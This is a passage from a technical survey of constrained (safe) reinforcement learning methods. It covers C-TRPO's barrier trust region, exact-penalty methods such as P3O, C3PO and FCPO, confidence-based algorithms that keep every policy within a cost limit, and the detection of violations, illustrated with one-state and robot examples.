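C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues introduced in *Embedding Safety into RL*, keeps the objective unchanged but changes how the trust region measures distance. If the old policy comes first in the formula, the KL divergence already grows without bound as the new policy approaches the edge of the set of policies. In the one-state example, it contains the term p_k ln(p_k/p), which grows without bound as the new p approaches 0, and a matching term that does the same as p approaches 1. C-TRPO adds a term that also grows without bound as the new policy approaches the cost limit.

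The wall comes from a convex function φ of the slack that becomes infinitely steep as the slack approaches zero, such as φ(x) = −ln x. Let m be the current slack and Δ = S_c(π′) − J_c(π_k) the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts for a new policy. The barrier divergence measures how far φ at the new slack, m − Δ, lies above the tangent to φ at the old slack:

D_B(π′) = φ(m − Δ) − φ(m) + φ′(m)Δ = −ln(1 − Δ/m) − Δ/m

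The update is then

maximise E[A_r(s, a)], subject to K(π′) + βD_B(π′) ≤ δ

where β sets the strength of the barrier. With the logarithm, D_B depends only on Δ/m, the share of the slack that the update would use. It is zero if the predicted cost stays the same and grows without bound as the share approaches 1. For any finite δ, the trust region therefore contains only policies whose predicted cost is below the limit.

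Suppose D_B has a limit of 0.193 and the KL divergence is too small to matter. Using half the slack gives D_B = ln 2 − 0.5 = 0.193, so each update can use exactly half. From p = 0.05, where the slack is 0.20, the next iterates are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.225. The slack halves with each update and is 0.0002 after ten, but the policy never crosses the cost limit. Unlike IPO, it does not stop at 0.20, because the divergence starts again from zero at each new iterate.

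Using only part of the slack also leaves room for estimation error. An update that uses half the estimated slack stays feasible if the estimate is less than twice the true slack. A CPO update may use all of the estimated slack, so any overestimate can cause a violation. Using half protects less near the limit, where a smaller error is enough to double the estimate. With batches of 1,000 independent steps, the estimate must be off by about four standard errors to double a true slack of 0.05, but by only 0.7 to double a true slack of 0.01.

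C-TRPO's smaller steps make it slower than CPO. When the example starts at p = 0.10 with δ = 0.01 and β = 1, and the KL divergence is also counted, C-TRPO needs 19 updates to come within 0.01 of the limit, while CPO reached the limit in four.

For a neural network, C-TRPO solves the update in the same way as TRPO, but replaces the matrix H with H + (β/m²)bbᵀ. The added term makes steps along the cost gradient b more expensive and leaves other directions unchanged. Inverting the new matrix gives a step in the direction

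H⁻¹(g − λb), with λ = βv/(m² + βw)

which has the same form as CPO's step. With plenty of slack, λ is close to zero. As the slack disappears, λ approaches v/w, CPO's value at zero slack, so the policy turns and moves alongside the limit. In the one-state example with β = 1, λ is already 0.54 at p = 0.05 and 0.98 at p = 0.20. CPO's multiplier was zero for its first three updates.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that the C-TRPO update approaches CPO's as the parameter β goes to zero. A very large β blocks almost any step that would raise the predicted cost. With several constraints, each adds its own barrier term to the divergence. C-TRPO needs more computation than TRPO mainly because it has to estimate the cost, as CPO does.

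### The central path

The fixed barrier has a best policy for each value of η. As η falls to zero, these policies trace a curve, called the central path, that ends at the constrained optimum. In the one-state example, the curve is p = 0.25 − η. IPO moves toward a single point on this path, while a classical interior-point method follows the path by lowering η in stages.

C-TRPO follows such a path without a schedule for η. With very small steps and no KL term, the policy in the example moves at a rate of

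dp/dt = (0.25 − p)²

because the logarithmic barrier scales each step by the square of the slack. If the initial slack is m₀, solving this equation gives a slack of 1/(t + 1/m₀) at time t. IPO leaves a slack of η, so the policy at time t is exactly where IPO would stop with η = 1/(t + 1/m₀). A run that starts at p = 0.05 passes p = 0.20 at t = 15 and carries on towards 0.25.

In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic and colleagues describe the general version of this result. The policy at time t maximises

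J_r(π) − (1/t)D(π, π_0)

where D is the divergence with the barrier included and π_0 is the starting policy. The weight 1/t fades as training goes on, and the bias fades with it.

They also argue that the route to the optimum matters when the policy is a neural network. The cost limit then forms a curved surface in the space of policies, and a run that reaches it too early may get stuck at a feasible policy with low reward. If so, staying well inside the limit early in training could raise the final reward instead of lowering it. They support this with a drawing and with learning curves they describe as hand-picked, which are evidence that the effect can occur but don't show how often it does.

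### What the theorems assume

"Embedding Safety into RL" contains two theorems about the small-step limit. The first states that the feasible set is invariant, so a policy that starts inside it never leaves. In the one-state example, this follows from the formula for the slack, which is positive at every t. The second states that the reward converges to the best feasible value. If several policies achieve that value, training converges to the one closest to the starting policy under the divergence D. That policy's costs equal their limits only where optimality requires it.

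Both theorems assume that training starts from a strictly feasible policy, that the policy changes continuously rather than in discrete updates, and that its returns and gradients are known exactly. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and every policy must visit every state with positive probability. The parametrisation must also be able to represent every policy and to move from it in any direction. A table with a separate score for each state and action meets this condition, but a typical network for robot control does not.

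Separate updates can have the same guarantee if the trust region uses the true cost return of each candidate policy. If the first policy is feasible and each update is solved exactly, every later policy is feasible too, however large δ is. But those cost returns are unknown because the learner has never run the candidates.

The practical version of C-TRPO therefore relies on the surrogate, which ignores changes in how often the policy visits each state. The warehouse robot from the previous section enters the aisle with probability 0.5 and, once there, drives fast with probability 0.5. If the cost limit is 0.45, an update that uses all the predicted slack can raise both probabilities to 0.7, for a predicted cost of 0.45 but a true cost of 0.49. An update that uses half the slack raises both to 0.6, and the true cost of 0.36 is within the limit.

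The worst-case bound on the next iterate's cost is barely better than CPO's. It replaces δ with δ − βD_B because the barrier uses up part of the trust region. If the barrier uses up half, the margin of 140 calculated for CPO falls to 99, which is still almost the highest possible cost.

Milosevic and colleagues also used a different function in their experiments, φ(x) = x ln x, because it performed better than the logarithm. The practical divergence is then

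D_B(π′) = Δ + (m − Δ) ln(1 − Δ/m)

At the limit, where Δ = m, this divergence equals m instead of growing without bound. Once the slack m is smaller than δ/β, the barrier term stays below the trust-region bound δ even at the limit, so it can't stop a step from reaching the limit by itself. Only the rule that rejects any policy predicted to reach the limit then prevents this, much like CPO's constraint. The idealised version doesn't have this weakness because it puts the old policy first in the divergence, which makes the divergence grow without bound at the limit even with x ln x. The two orders give similar values only for small steps.

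Errors in the measured slack can also lead to an update that puts the policy over the limit. The barrier is undefined there, so C-TRPO switches to updates that only lower the cost.

### Barrier strength and noisy costs

"Embedding Safety into RL" tests the settings in two ablations on AntVelocity, where a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In the first, raising β made the robot keep to the cost limit more strictly, but reward began to fall above β = 1. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, because the barrier term depends on estimated costs, which are less reliable than the KL divergence. They recommend β = 1 and used it in all their main experiments. Since the x ln x barrier scales with the units of cost, a task with very different costs may need a different value.

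The second ablation added random noise to the network's estimates of future cost. Cost regret grew with the amount of noise, but the final reward fell only slightly even with a standard deviation of 0.5. An engineer watching the reward curve would therefore get little warning that the cost estimates had become unreliable. Both results come from a single task, and they don't show how C-TRPO behaves when the errors are all in the same direction, such as when a network consistently underestimates rare collisions.

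In a further comparison over eight tasks, C-TRPO had lower cost regret than CPO, even without its rule for returning from an infeasible policy and with CPO using that rule. This suggests that the changed trust region accounts for much of the gain in safety.

### Exact penalties

A penalty method subtracts something from the objective when the policy breaks the limit and nothing when it doesn't. An exact penalty does this with a sharp corner:

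maximise J_r(π) − κ max(0, J_c(π) − d)

In the one-state example, the slope of this objective is 1 below p = 0.25 and 1 − κ above it, so the maximum is exactly at 0.25 for any κ greater than 1. The quadratic penalty used by some Lagrangian variants has zero slope at the limit, so a small violation incurs almost no penalty and the maximum lies above the limit at any finite weight.

The general argument uses the tangent inequality from the section on Lagrangian methods, in which R(d) is the best feasible reward and λ* the correct multiplier. Subtracting κ(J_c(π) − d) from both sides gives, for an infeasible policy,

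J_r(π) − κ(J_c(π) − d) ≤ R(d) − (κ − λ*)(J_c(π) − d)

If κ > λ*, the right side is less than R(d), so every infeasible policy scores worse than the best feasible one. The penalty is zero for feasible policies, so the two problems have the same solutions. With several constraints, κ has to exceed the largest of their multipliers.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply exact penalties to constrained policy optimisation, in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They state the result for κ ≥ λ*, but κ = λ* isn't enough. In the example, where λ* = 1, setting κ = 1 gives every p from 0.25 to 1 the same score.

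The inequality also assumes that the policy class is rich enough for strong duality. If a robot can only choose "fast" every time or "slow" every time, "slow" scores 0 and "fast" scores 1 − 0.75κ. For "slow" to score higher, κ must exceed 1.33, even though λ* is 1 for the full set of policies. In general, κ must exceed the reward gained per unit of excess cost for every possible violation.

Rounding off the penalty's corner brings the bias back. P2BPO, a 2024 method by Dey and colleagues, does this by replacing the maximum with a softplus. The penalty then starts before the limit, and the best policy depends on κ.

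### P3O and the choice of penalty weight

Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O), by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, applies the exact penalty to PPO. At each update it maximises the reward surrogate minus κ times the predicted violation. It clips the probability ratio π′(a | s)/π(a | s) in both terms, taking the lower of the clipped and unclipped estimates for reward and the higher for cost. Moving a probability beyond the clipping range therefore cannot lower the cost estimate any further, but any increase in cost still counts in full. P3O needs no Fisher matrix, and each further constraint only adds another penalty term.

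The weight κ must be larger than an unknown multiplier, λ*, but a very large κ increases the error from using the old policy's states. Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that this error grows in proportion to κ, the number of constraints and the square root of the KL divergence. It grows with κ because the penalty multiplies any mistake in the predicted cost by κ. Slater's condition gives an upper bound on λ* that can serve as a starting point for choosing κ, but this bound can be far larger than λ*.

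One version of P3O raises κ by a constant factor during each update until it reaches a maximum. The other keeps κ fixed and rescales the advantages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025), which uses the rescaled version with a separate weight for each constraint, gives the formula for the violation:

normalised cost advantage + ( (1 − γ)(J_c − d) + μ_c ) / σ_c

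Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the cost advantages in the batch. Normalising subtracts μ_c and divides by σ_c, so the second term adds the mean back and puts the violation on the same scale, which leaves the constraint unchanged. The effective weight in the original units is κσ_r/σ_c, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward advantages. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies both σ_r and λ* by 10, so the same κ still works. Normalising removes the dependence on units, but a task's multiplier can still be larger than the chosen κ allows for.

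### Why exact penalties permit violations

The theorem on exact penalties applies to the optimal policy, not the iterates leading to it. Inside the limit, the penalty is zero, so nothing slows the policy as it approaches the limit. In the one-state objective with κ = 3, the slope is 1 below the limit and −2 above it. With gradient steps of size 0.1, p moves from 0.20 to 0.30, drops to 0.10, and returns to 0.20, so one iterate in three violates the limit as the cycle repeats. A step size of 0.01 keeps the excess to at most 0.01, but the steps still don't shrink near the optimum because the slope doesn't approach zero there.

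P3O takes many small gradient steps on each batch, which reduces this overshoot. But as with CPO, a policy at the limit can still cross it if an unrepresentative batch makes the surrogate underestimate the cost.

Penalty methods can continue training from an infeasible policy because the penalty is defined everywhere. With κ = 3 and a start at p = 0.40, the objective that improves reward inside the limit also moves the policy back towards the limit. P3O therefore needs neither a feasible start nor separate recovery steps. However, if κ is only slightly larger than λ*, this correction is weak and the policy may stay infeasible for many updates.

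### C3PO: a penalty line that moves with the policy

Central path proximal policy optimization (C3PO) combines the smaller steps of C-TRPO with the exact penalty of P3O. Limiting the logarithmic barrier divergence to δ_B is the same as letting the predicted cost rise by at most a fixed fraction w of the slack, where

w = 1 + W(−e^(−δ_B − 1))

and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ. A δ_B of 0.193 gives w = 0.5, the half-slack steps of the one-state example. For cost increases, C3PO can thus replace the barrier with a straight line and penalise only what lies beyond it:

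maximise E[A_r(s, a)] − κ max(0, Δ − wm)

PPO's clipping replaces the KL limit. The engineer sets w directly, so training never has to evaluate the Lambert function or the barrier.

If the current policy is infeasible, m is negative and C3PO uses m in place of wm, which makes its penalty identical to P3O's. The penalties are also identical when w = 1. When w is below 1, the line lies inside the limit and moves closer to it as the policy does, so it slows the policy without adding a permanent bias. P2BPO's smoothed penalty stays in one place.

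Milosevic and colleagues use κ = 30 and w = 0.05, so an update can use 5% of the slack before it incurs a penalty. In the one-state example, a policy that starts at p = 0.05 and uses exactly 5% of the remaining slack in each update needs 59 updates to come within 0.01 of the limit, compared with five for w = 0.5. In return, a gradient step can overshoot the 5% mark by up to 95% of the slack without breaking the limit, though this margin is very small near the limit.

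C3PO's penalised update provably has the same solutions as the barrier version when the predicted cost rises and κ is large enough, but the proof doesn't bound the cost of any iterate. Milosevic and colleagues present C3PO as a method for feasibility at convergence and leave theoretical guarantees to future work. They also change κ on a linear schedule, which lets an engineer who trains only in simulation use a weak penalty early on, when violations do no harm.

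### Joining the penalty to a trust region

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from CPO's problem instead, which has no solution when the trust region contains no feasible policy. Their method, FCPO, adds a variable ξ that measures how far the predicted cost is below the limit:

maximise E[A_r(s, a)]/(1 − γ) − σ max(0, −ξ), subject to S_c(π′) − d + ξ = 0 and K(π′) ≤ δ

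A negative ξ represents a violation, and σ has the same role as κ. Every policy in the trust region now satisfies the constraint for some ξ, so the problem always has a solution.

An idealised version replaces the KL limit with the worst-case margins that CPO's theory puts on both surrogates. Sun and colleagues prove that, if σ is large enough, this version keeps a feasible policy feasible while improving its reward, and never increases an infeasible policy's violation. It therefore doesn't need a feasible start, but the margins again require tiny steps, so the practical method uses the KL limit.

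The practical guarantee is CPO's worst-case bound plus −ξ. If an update can't bring the predicted cost below the limit, this term adds the remaining excess to the usual margin, so the bound is no more useful than CPO's.

FCPO handles the sharp corner of the penalty using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into simpler parts. Each round first improves the policy with the corner replaced by a quadratic penalty of weight ρ. It then computes the best ξ from a simple formula and adds ρ(S_c(π′) − d + ξ) to a multiplier λ. In the one-state example without a KL limit, with σ = 5, ρ = 4 and initial values λ = ξ = 0, the first round gives p = 0.5 and raises λ to 1. The second gives p = 0.25, the optimum. Both rounds use the same batch, so the learner never runs the policy with p = 0.5.

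The choice of ξ also keeps λ between 0 and σ. The penalty weight σ is therefore a ceiling on the multiplier, and once it is above λ*, raising it further should make little difference. Sun and colleagues tried σ = 5, 10, 20 and 40 in eight simulated tasks and found only small changes in most of them. On the humanoid, for example, the reward ranged from 6,452 to 6,539. For a neural network, FCPO takes the policy step with PPO's clipping and stops once the KL divergence exceeds its limit, so the exact convergence of the small example doesn't carry over.

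In the main comparison, FCPO earned the most reward in all eight tasks and kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in six. In the other two, both Goal tasks, its costs were 29.8 and 31.4. P3O earned almost no reward in the Goal tasks, and its cost on the humanoid was 286. Sun and colleagues attribute P3O's results to the difficulty of choosing its penalty weight, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues found P3O stable over a wide range of weights. The comparison can't show whether the weight was the cause, because FCPO differs from P3O in more than how it sets the weight.

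The reported results for CPO and P3O in the CarCircle task are identical, including the standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying error. Each evaluation used a policy from a single training seed, tested with ten different seeds, so the results do not measure variation between training runs. The evaluation also switched off the policy's randomness, which raised FCPO's reward in PointCircle from about 47 to 96. The training updates limited the cost of the random policy, so the evaluated costs are not evidence that the policies stayed within the limit during training.

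## Guaranteeing feasibility from limited data

The trust-region and barrier methods described so far treat a policy's estimated cost as the true cost, so a misleading batch of data can lead them to a policy that exceeds the limit. Confidence-based methods calculate how wrong the estimate could be and run only policies that would be feasible even with an error that large. This keeps every iterate feasible with a chosen probability, even though the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. These methods need a strictly feasible first policy and a lot of data, and their proofs rely on assumptions that neural networks mostly fail to meet.

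### How much margin certainty takes

The margin usually comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let ĉ be the average of n independent costs between 0 and 1, and c̄ the true mean. Then

P(c̄ ≥ ĉ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives a margin of ε = √(ln 20 / 2n) at 95% confidence.

Suppose that the learner in the one-state example measures the cost of each step without knowing which action causes it. It knows only that raising p raises the average cost by at most the same amount. It starts at p = 0.10, which it knows to be feasible. After 100 steps with a measured average of 0.10, the margin is 0.122, so the true average is below 0.222 with 95% confidence. The learner can therefore raise p by 0.028, to 0.128. With more data at p = 0.10, it can go further:

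| Steps observed | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.122 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Highest certified p | 0.128 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.246 |

Since reward equals p, guaranteeing feasibility means giving up about half of the best feasible reward after 100 steps and 5% after 10,000. Halving the lost reward takes four times as many steps.

The 95% applies to a single check. For 1,000 checks to all hold with 95% probability, it is enough that each fails with probability at most 0.05/1,000. This replaces ln 20 with ln 20,000 and makes the margin 1.8 times larger. After 100 steps the margin is 0.223, which exceeds the starting policy's slack of 0.15, so the data can't yet confirm that even p = 0.10 is feasible. The learner has to keep running p = 0.10 for about 220 steps, relying on prior knowledge. Many of the algorithms below have such a waiting phase, and it can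 be very long.

The learner must infer a new policy's cost from data gathered under policies already known to be safe, because the guarantee also covers the new policy's first run. In the example, the limit on how fast cost rises with p made this possible. Model-free algorithms similarly use a limit on how fast the cost return can change with the policy's parameters. Model-based algorithms instead estimate the cost and next-state probabilities of each action, then use these estimates to calculate the cost of any policy.

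### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, introduced OptPess-LP, a model-based algorithm. The setting has S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The algorithm is given a strictly feasible policy π₀ and its cost return c₀, which together determine the slack ξ = d − c₀.

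Before each episode, the learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step. From these N visits it estimates the reward r̂, the cost ĉ and the next-state probabilities. Every estimate has a confidence radius of β = √(Z/N), where Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ) and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The learner then replaces the estimated cost with a pessimistic one:

c⁺ = ĉ + (1 + HS)β

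The 1 covers the error in the cost, and HS covers errors in the next-state probabilities, because each of the S next states could be up to β more likely than estimated and could lead to at most H of further cost.

Pessimism alone would stall learning, because a rarely tried action looks expensive and so stays untried. The learner therefore adds a bonus to the reward of such actions:

r⁺ = r̂ + (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/ξ)β

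The learner then checks the pessimistic cost of π₀. If this cost is at least halfway from c₀ to d, it runs π₀ again. Otherwise, it uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d.

The factor H/ξ in the bonus compensates for the policies that pessimism excludes, which often include the best feasible policy π*. A mixture of π* and π₀ has a lower expected cost than π*, and it satisfies the pessimistic constraint if the share of π* is small enough. The bonus is large enough to raise this mixture's optimistic reward to at least the true reward of π*. If π₀ has less slack, the mixture can include less of π*, so the bonus must be larger. The learner's policy has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, so any reward it loses compared with π* comes from estimation errors, which shrink with more data.

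With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP runs is feasible. The algorithm's reward regret, the total reward lost compared with always running π*, grows as (H³/ξ)√(S³AK), ignoring constants and logarithms. The average reward lost per episode therefore approaches zero.

These radii are much wider than the simple Hoeffding margin. In the one-state example with one-step episodes, p = 0.10 as π₀, K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm runs π₀ for about 20,000 episodes, compared with 220 steps in the calculation above. It then jumps to p = 0.167 and reaches about 0.21 by the end. These results assume that the visit counts match their expected values. Part of the difference comes from allowing for errors in next-state probabilities, which can't occur when there is only one state.

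For larger problems, the bound on the waiting phase grows as H⁴S³A, divided by ξ² when ξ is below 1 and by ξ otherwise. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ξ = 1, the bound is 40 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) shortens this phase. Besides adding the reward bonus, its algorithm picks the most favourable set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. Under these probabilities, a policy may seem to avoid high-cost states that it will actually reach. The pessimistic cost includes a margin for this difference, so the policy is still feasible under the true probabilities. DOPE also uses narrower confidence intervals for transitions whose outcome rarely varies. Its regret bound is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √S, and its waiting phase lasts on the order of S²AH⁴/ξ² episodes, or 4 million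 in the same problem.

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE and OptPess-LP on small simulated problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one, a wireless base station has to keep a media buffer from running empty but may use its fast service in only half of the ten steps on average. Neither algorithm violated the limit, while a method by Efroni and colleagues without pessimism violated it substantially. OptPess-LP stayed on its starting policy for so long that its regret grew linearly, while DOPE moved on sooner. Starting policies closer to the limit lowered DOPE's regret only slightly, so an engineer can choose a cautious one without losing much reward. However, the streaming problem has only 21 states, and another test problem has three.

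### Mixing in a safe policy, or learning without one

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* avoids the waiting phase by using the safe policy differently. This 2026 paper considers rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm runs the safe policy with probability q and a policy it is still learning about otherwise. If no policy can cost more than L, the mixture is feasible whenever

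q c₀ + (1 − q)L ≤ d

In the one-state example, with c₀ = 0.10 and L = 1, this allows 1 − q = 1/6, so the learner can run any policy in one episode out of six before it has any data. As it gathers evidence that the other policy has a cost below L, it can run that policy more often. This is feasible because the limit applies to expected cost, but if cost measures collisions, one episode in six could be as dangerous as the task permits.

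For learners without a known safe policy, Liu, Zhou and colleagues have a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires knowing only that some policy has a cost return of c₀. It adjusts a Lagrange multiplier under a limit that starts tighter and relaxes over time. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. However, episodes under the limit offset those over it in this total, so the constant doesn't bound cost regret.

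*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound without such cancellation for a learner that must first estimate a safe policy. Violations occur only during the estimation phase, so their sum is at most the length of that phase times the largest possible violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also assumes only that a safe policy exists, but it limits the expected cost of each step instead of the episode's total. It allows violations during exploration and proves a bound on their sum that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

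### From tables to features

OptPess-LP and DOPE store separate estimates for every state, and their linear programs grow with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence on the number of states for linear CMDPs, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in a fixed set of F features of each state and action. A visit to one state therefore also gives information about others with similar features. An earlier algorithm for these problems allowed constraint violations, and its computation grew as K^H for K episodes of H steps, which is 10^30 for 1,000 episodes of ten steps.

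Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, runs the safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain. In a simplified problem with one step per episode, it does so whenever the confidence margin exceeds half the safe policy's slack. They prove that the number of episodes that run the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training. In all other episodes, the algorithm replaces the linear program with a bisection search for a single parameter that balances optimism about reward against pessimism about cost.

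With high probability, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit, and the regret grows as (1/ξ)√(F⁵H⁸K). For methods with a separate entry per state, the best bound that Kitamura and colleagues list is (1/ξ)√(S²AH⁵K). With ten features (F), ten steps (H) and four actions (A), the new bound is smaller only when there are more than 5,000 states (S), though the saving in computation may matter with fewer states. The proof covers only one constraint. It is an open question whether any algorithm can stay feasible throughout training without the factor 1/ξ in its regret.

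### LB-SGD: letting the data set the step size

LB-SGD uses gradient ascent on the same logarithmic barrier as IPO, but it calculates a safe step size from the data at each update. It doesn't estimate transition probabilities. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022) developed it for general optimisation problems with noisy measurements in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) adapted it to CMDPs in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*.

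The learner runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates the slack and the gradients of reward and cost. The gradient of IPO's objective, with barrier strength η, then gives the direction of the next step. To decide how far to go, it uses a lower confidence bound m⁻ on the slack and an upper bound v on how fast the slack changes in that direction. It also needs a constant M that limits the curvature of the cost return. The step is no longer than

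m⁻ / (√(Mm⁻) + 2v)

Over a step of length ℓ, the slack can fall by at most vℓ + Mℓ²/2. For any step up to the maximum length, this is at most half of the certified slack m⁻, so the new policy keeps at least the other half. A second rule shortens the step further where the barrier is steep.

In the one-state example, v = 1 and M = 0 because cost is linear in p. Suppose η = 0.02, each update uses 10,000 steps of data, and the estimates happen to be exact. The learner still subtracts the Hoeffding margin of 0.012 from the slack. From p = 0.10, the next four iterates are 0.169, 0.191, 0.200 and 0.205. The iterates approach 0.23, the limit set by the barrier's bias.

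Estimating the barrier's gradient to a given accuracy takes more episodes as the policy nears the cost limit. The number that Ni and Kamgarpour need grows as 1/m⁴, where m is the true slack, so halving the slack requires 16 times as many. LB-SGD needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples for its last iterate to come within ε of the best feasible reward, apart from an error that depends on which policies the network can represent. Every iterate is feasible with high probability. An earlier policy-gradient method that guarantees zero violation only on average needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so for ε = 0.1, keeping every iterate feasible takes roughly 100 times as much data.

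The theorem's bound is too large to guide the choice of batch size in practice. For a problem with one constraint, the full bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)^−22, which is 10^44 at γ = 0.99. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration inherently requires this much data or whether the requirement comes from their method and analysis.

In a grid world experiment, LB-SGD stayed feasible throughout and needed fewer samples than a primal-dual method with a guarantee for its last iterate. IPO and the primal-dual method also stayed feasible, but only after their step sizes were tuned by hand. On real equipment, the trial runs for such tuning could exceed the limit.

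### The price of exact feasibility

Even if only the final policy matters, ruling out any violation takes more data than allowing a small one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) compares these requirements for discounted problems with a simulator that can sample any state and action. Both require a reward within ε of the best, but relaxed feasibility allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

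Wei, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, compare the two for long-run average reward and cost, again with a simulator. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SA(B + W)/ε² samples. B is the longest expected time before a policy settles into the states it keeps visiting, and W measures how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. Strict feasibility takes

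SA(B + W) / (ε²ζ²)

where ζ is the Slater gap, the largest slack that any policy has. If the most cautious policy is only 0.1 below the limit, strict feasibility takes 100 times as much data.

The extra factor arises because the learner has to tighten the limit by some Δ larger than its estimation error. This lowers the reward by about λ*Δ, where λ* is the correct multiplier. Slater's condition guarantees only that λ* is at most about 1/ζ, so keeping the loss below ε requires a Δ of about εζ. The learner must then estimate costs to within εζ instead of ε, which multiplies the number of samples by about 1/ζ² because that number grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. In the one-state example, ζ = 0.25, so the factor is 16. But λ* is only 1 there, so lowering the limit by 0.01 reduces the reward by only 0.01, and the extra data isn't needed.

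Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ζ² in the worst case. They keep this factor in a revised version of their paper but make narrower claims. The revised upper bounds assume a limit on how much discounted returns vary, and part of the revised lower bound applies only to algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

Strict feasibility in this sense still allows risky behaviour, because the result is a mixture that draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever. In the one-state example, a mixture that draws "always fast" with probability 0.25 and "always slow" otherwise is strictly feasible, but a quarter of the machines running it would exceed the limit fourfold for as long as they operate.

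The same trade-off appears when the learner has no simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes and strict feasibility takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². Since ζ here is a total over H steps, the gap per step is ζ/H, and the factor is again one over its square. Both guarantees apply only to the policy that the algorithm returns, so the policies that collect the data may exceed the limit.

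### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The model-based proofs fail first because they need repeated visits to the same state. A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to the same state, so its visit counts stay near zero and the confidence intervals barely shrink. Linear CMDPs avoid this by sharing data between states, but their features are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses learned features, but its guarantees cover only cumulative violation and don't imply that each episode is safe.

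LB-SGD can use a neural network, but its proof makes assumptions that are hard to meet or verify. Some affect only the final reward, including relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires the non-zero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix to stay above a positive constant. With the parametrisation p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the matrix in the one-state example is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that networks with a softmax output, the usual choice for discrete actions, violate the assumption for the same reason. This is a problem because the best policy for a CMDP can be deterministic in all but a few states. Keeping the network's parameters within a bounded range restores the assumption but can exclude the best policy.

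The feasibility guarantee also depends on the step-size rule having valid upper bounds on the gradient and curvature of the policy's log-probabilities. An engineer can calculate these for simple policies, but a deep network with unbounded weights may have no finite bounds, and guessing one too low makes the steps too long. The proof also assumes that every policy near a cost limit has a direction in which all slacks rise at some minimum rate. Without this assumption, the slack can shrink to the order of e^(−1/η). For η = 0.02, that is about 10^−22, which is too small to estimate from any realistic batch with the accuracy needed to continue safely.

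Measuring a policy's cost directly requires no assumptions about the network, only independent episodes and a known maximum cost. But Hoeffding's inequality gives very wide margins. In a task with 1,000 steps per episode, a cost of at most 1 per step and a limit of 25 on the total, 50 episodes give a margin of 173. Reducing it to 5 takes about 60,000 episodes for a single policy. Confidence intervals based on the measured variance, which DOPE uses for transitions, can be much narrower if the cost varies little between episodes. With either method, the guarantee covers only the policy that produced the data, so it no longer applies after the next update.

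## When the policy becomes infeasible: detection and recovery

All the solvers described so far can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit, because their guarantees allow a margin, depend on estimates or hold only with high probability. The learner then has to detect the violation from sampled costs, which can fall below the limit even when the policy's expected cost is above it. It also has to bring the policy back within the limit, and updates that only lower the cost can leave a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward.

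### False acceptance

Suppose the policy in the one-state example has p = 0.30, so its expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.05. The learner runs it for 100 steps and accepts it if the average cost is at most 0.25. The policy chooses "fast" 30 times on average, but in about 16% of batches it does so 25 times or fewer and passes. With 1,000 steps, the chance of passing is below one in a thousand. A feasible policy can also fail. At p = 0.20, about 9% of 100-step batches have an average cost above 0.25.

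A false alarm loses some reward because the learner lowers the cost of an already feasible policy. A false acceptance can make the violation worse. For example, an estimate of 0.24 leads CPO to raise p from 0.30 to 0.31. The new policy passes the next test about 12% of the time, so a long series of false acceptances is unlikely if errors in successive batches are independent.

### Learned cost values that are too low

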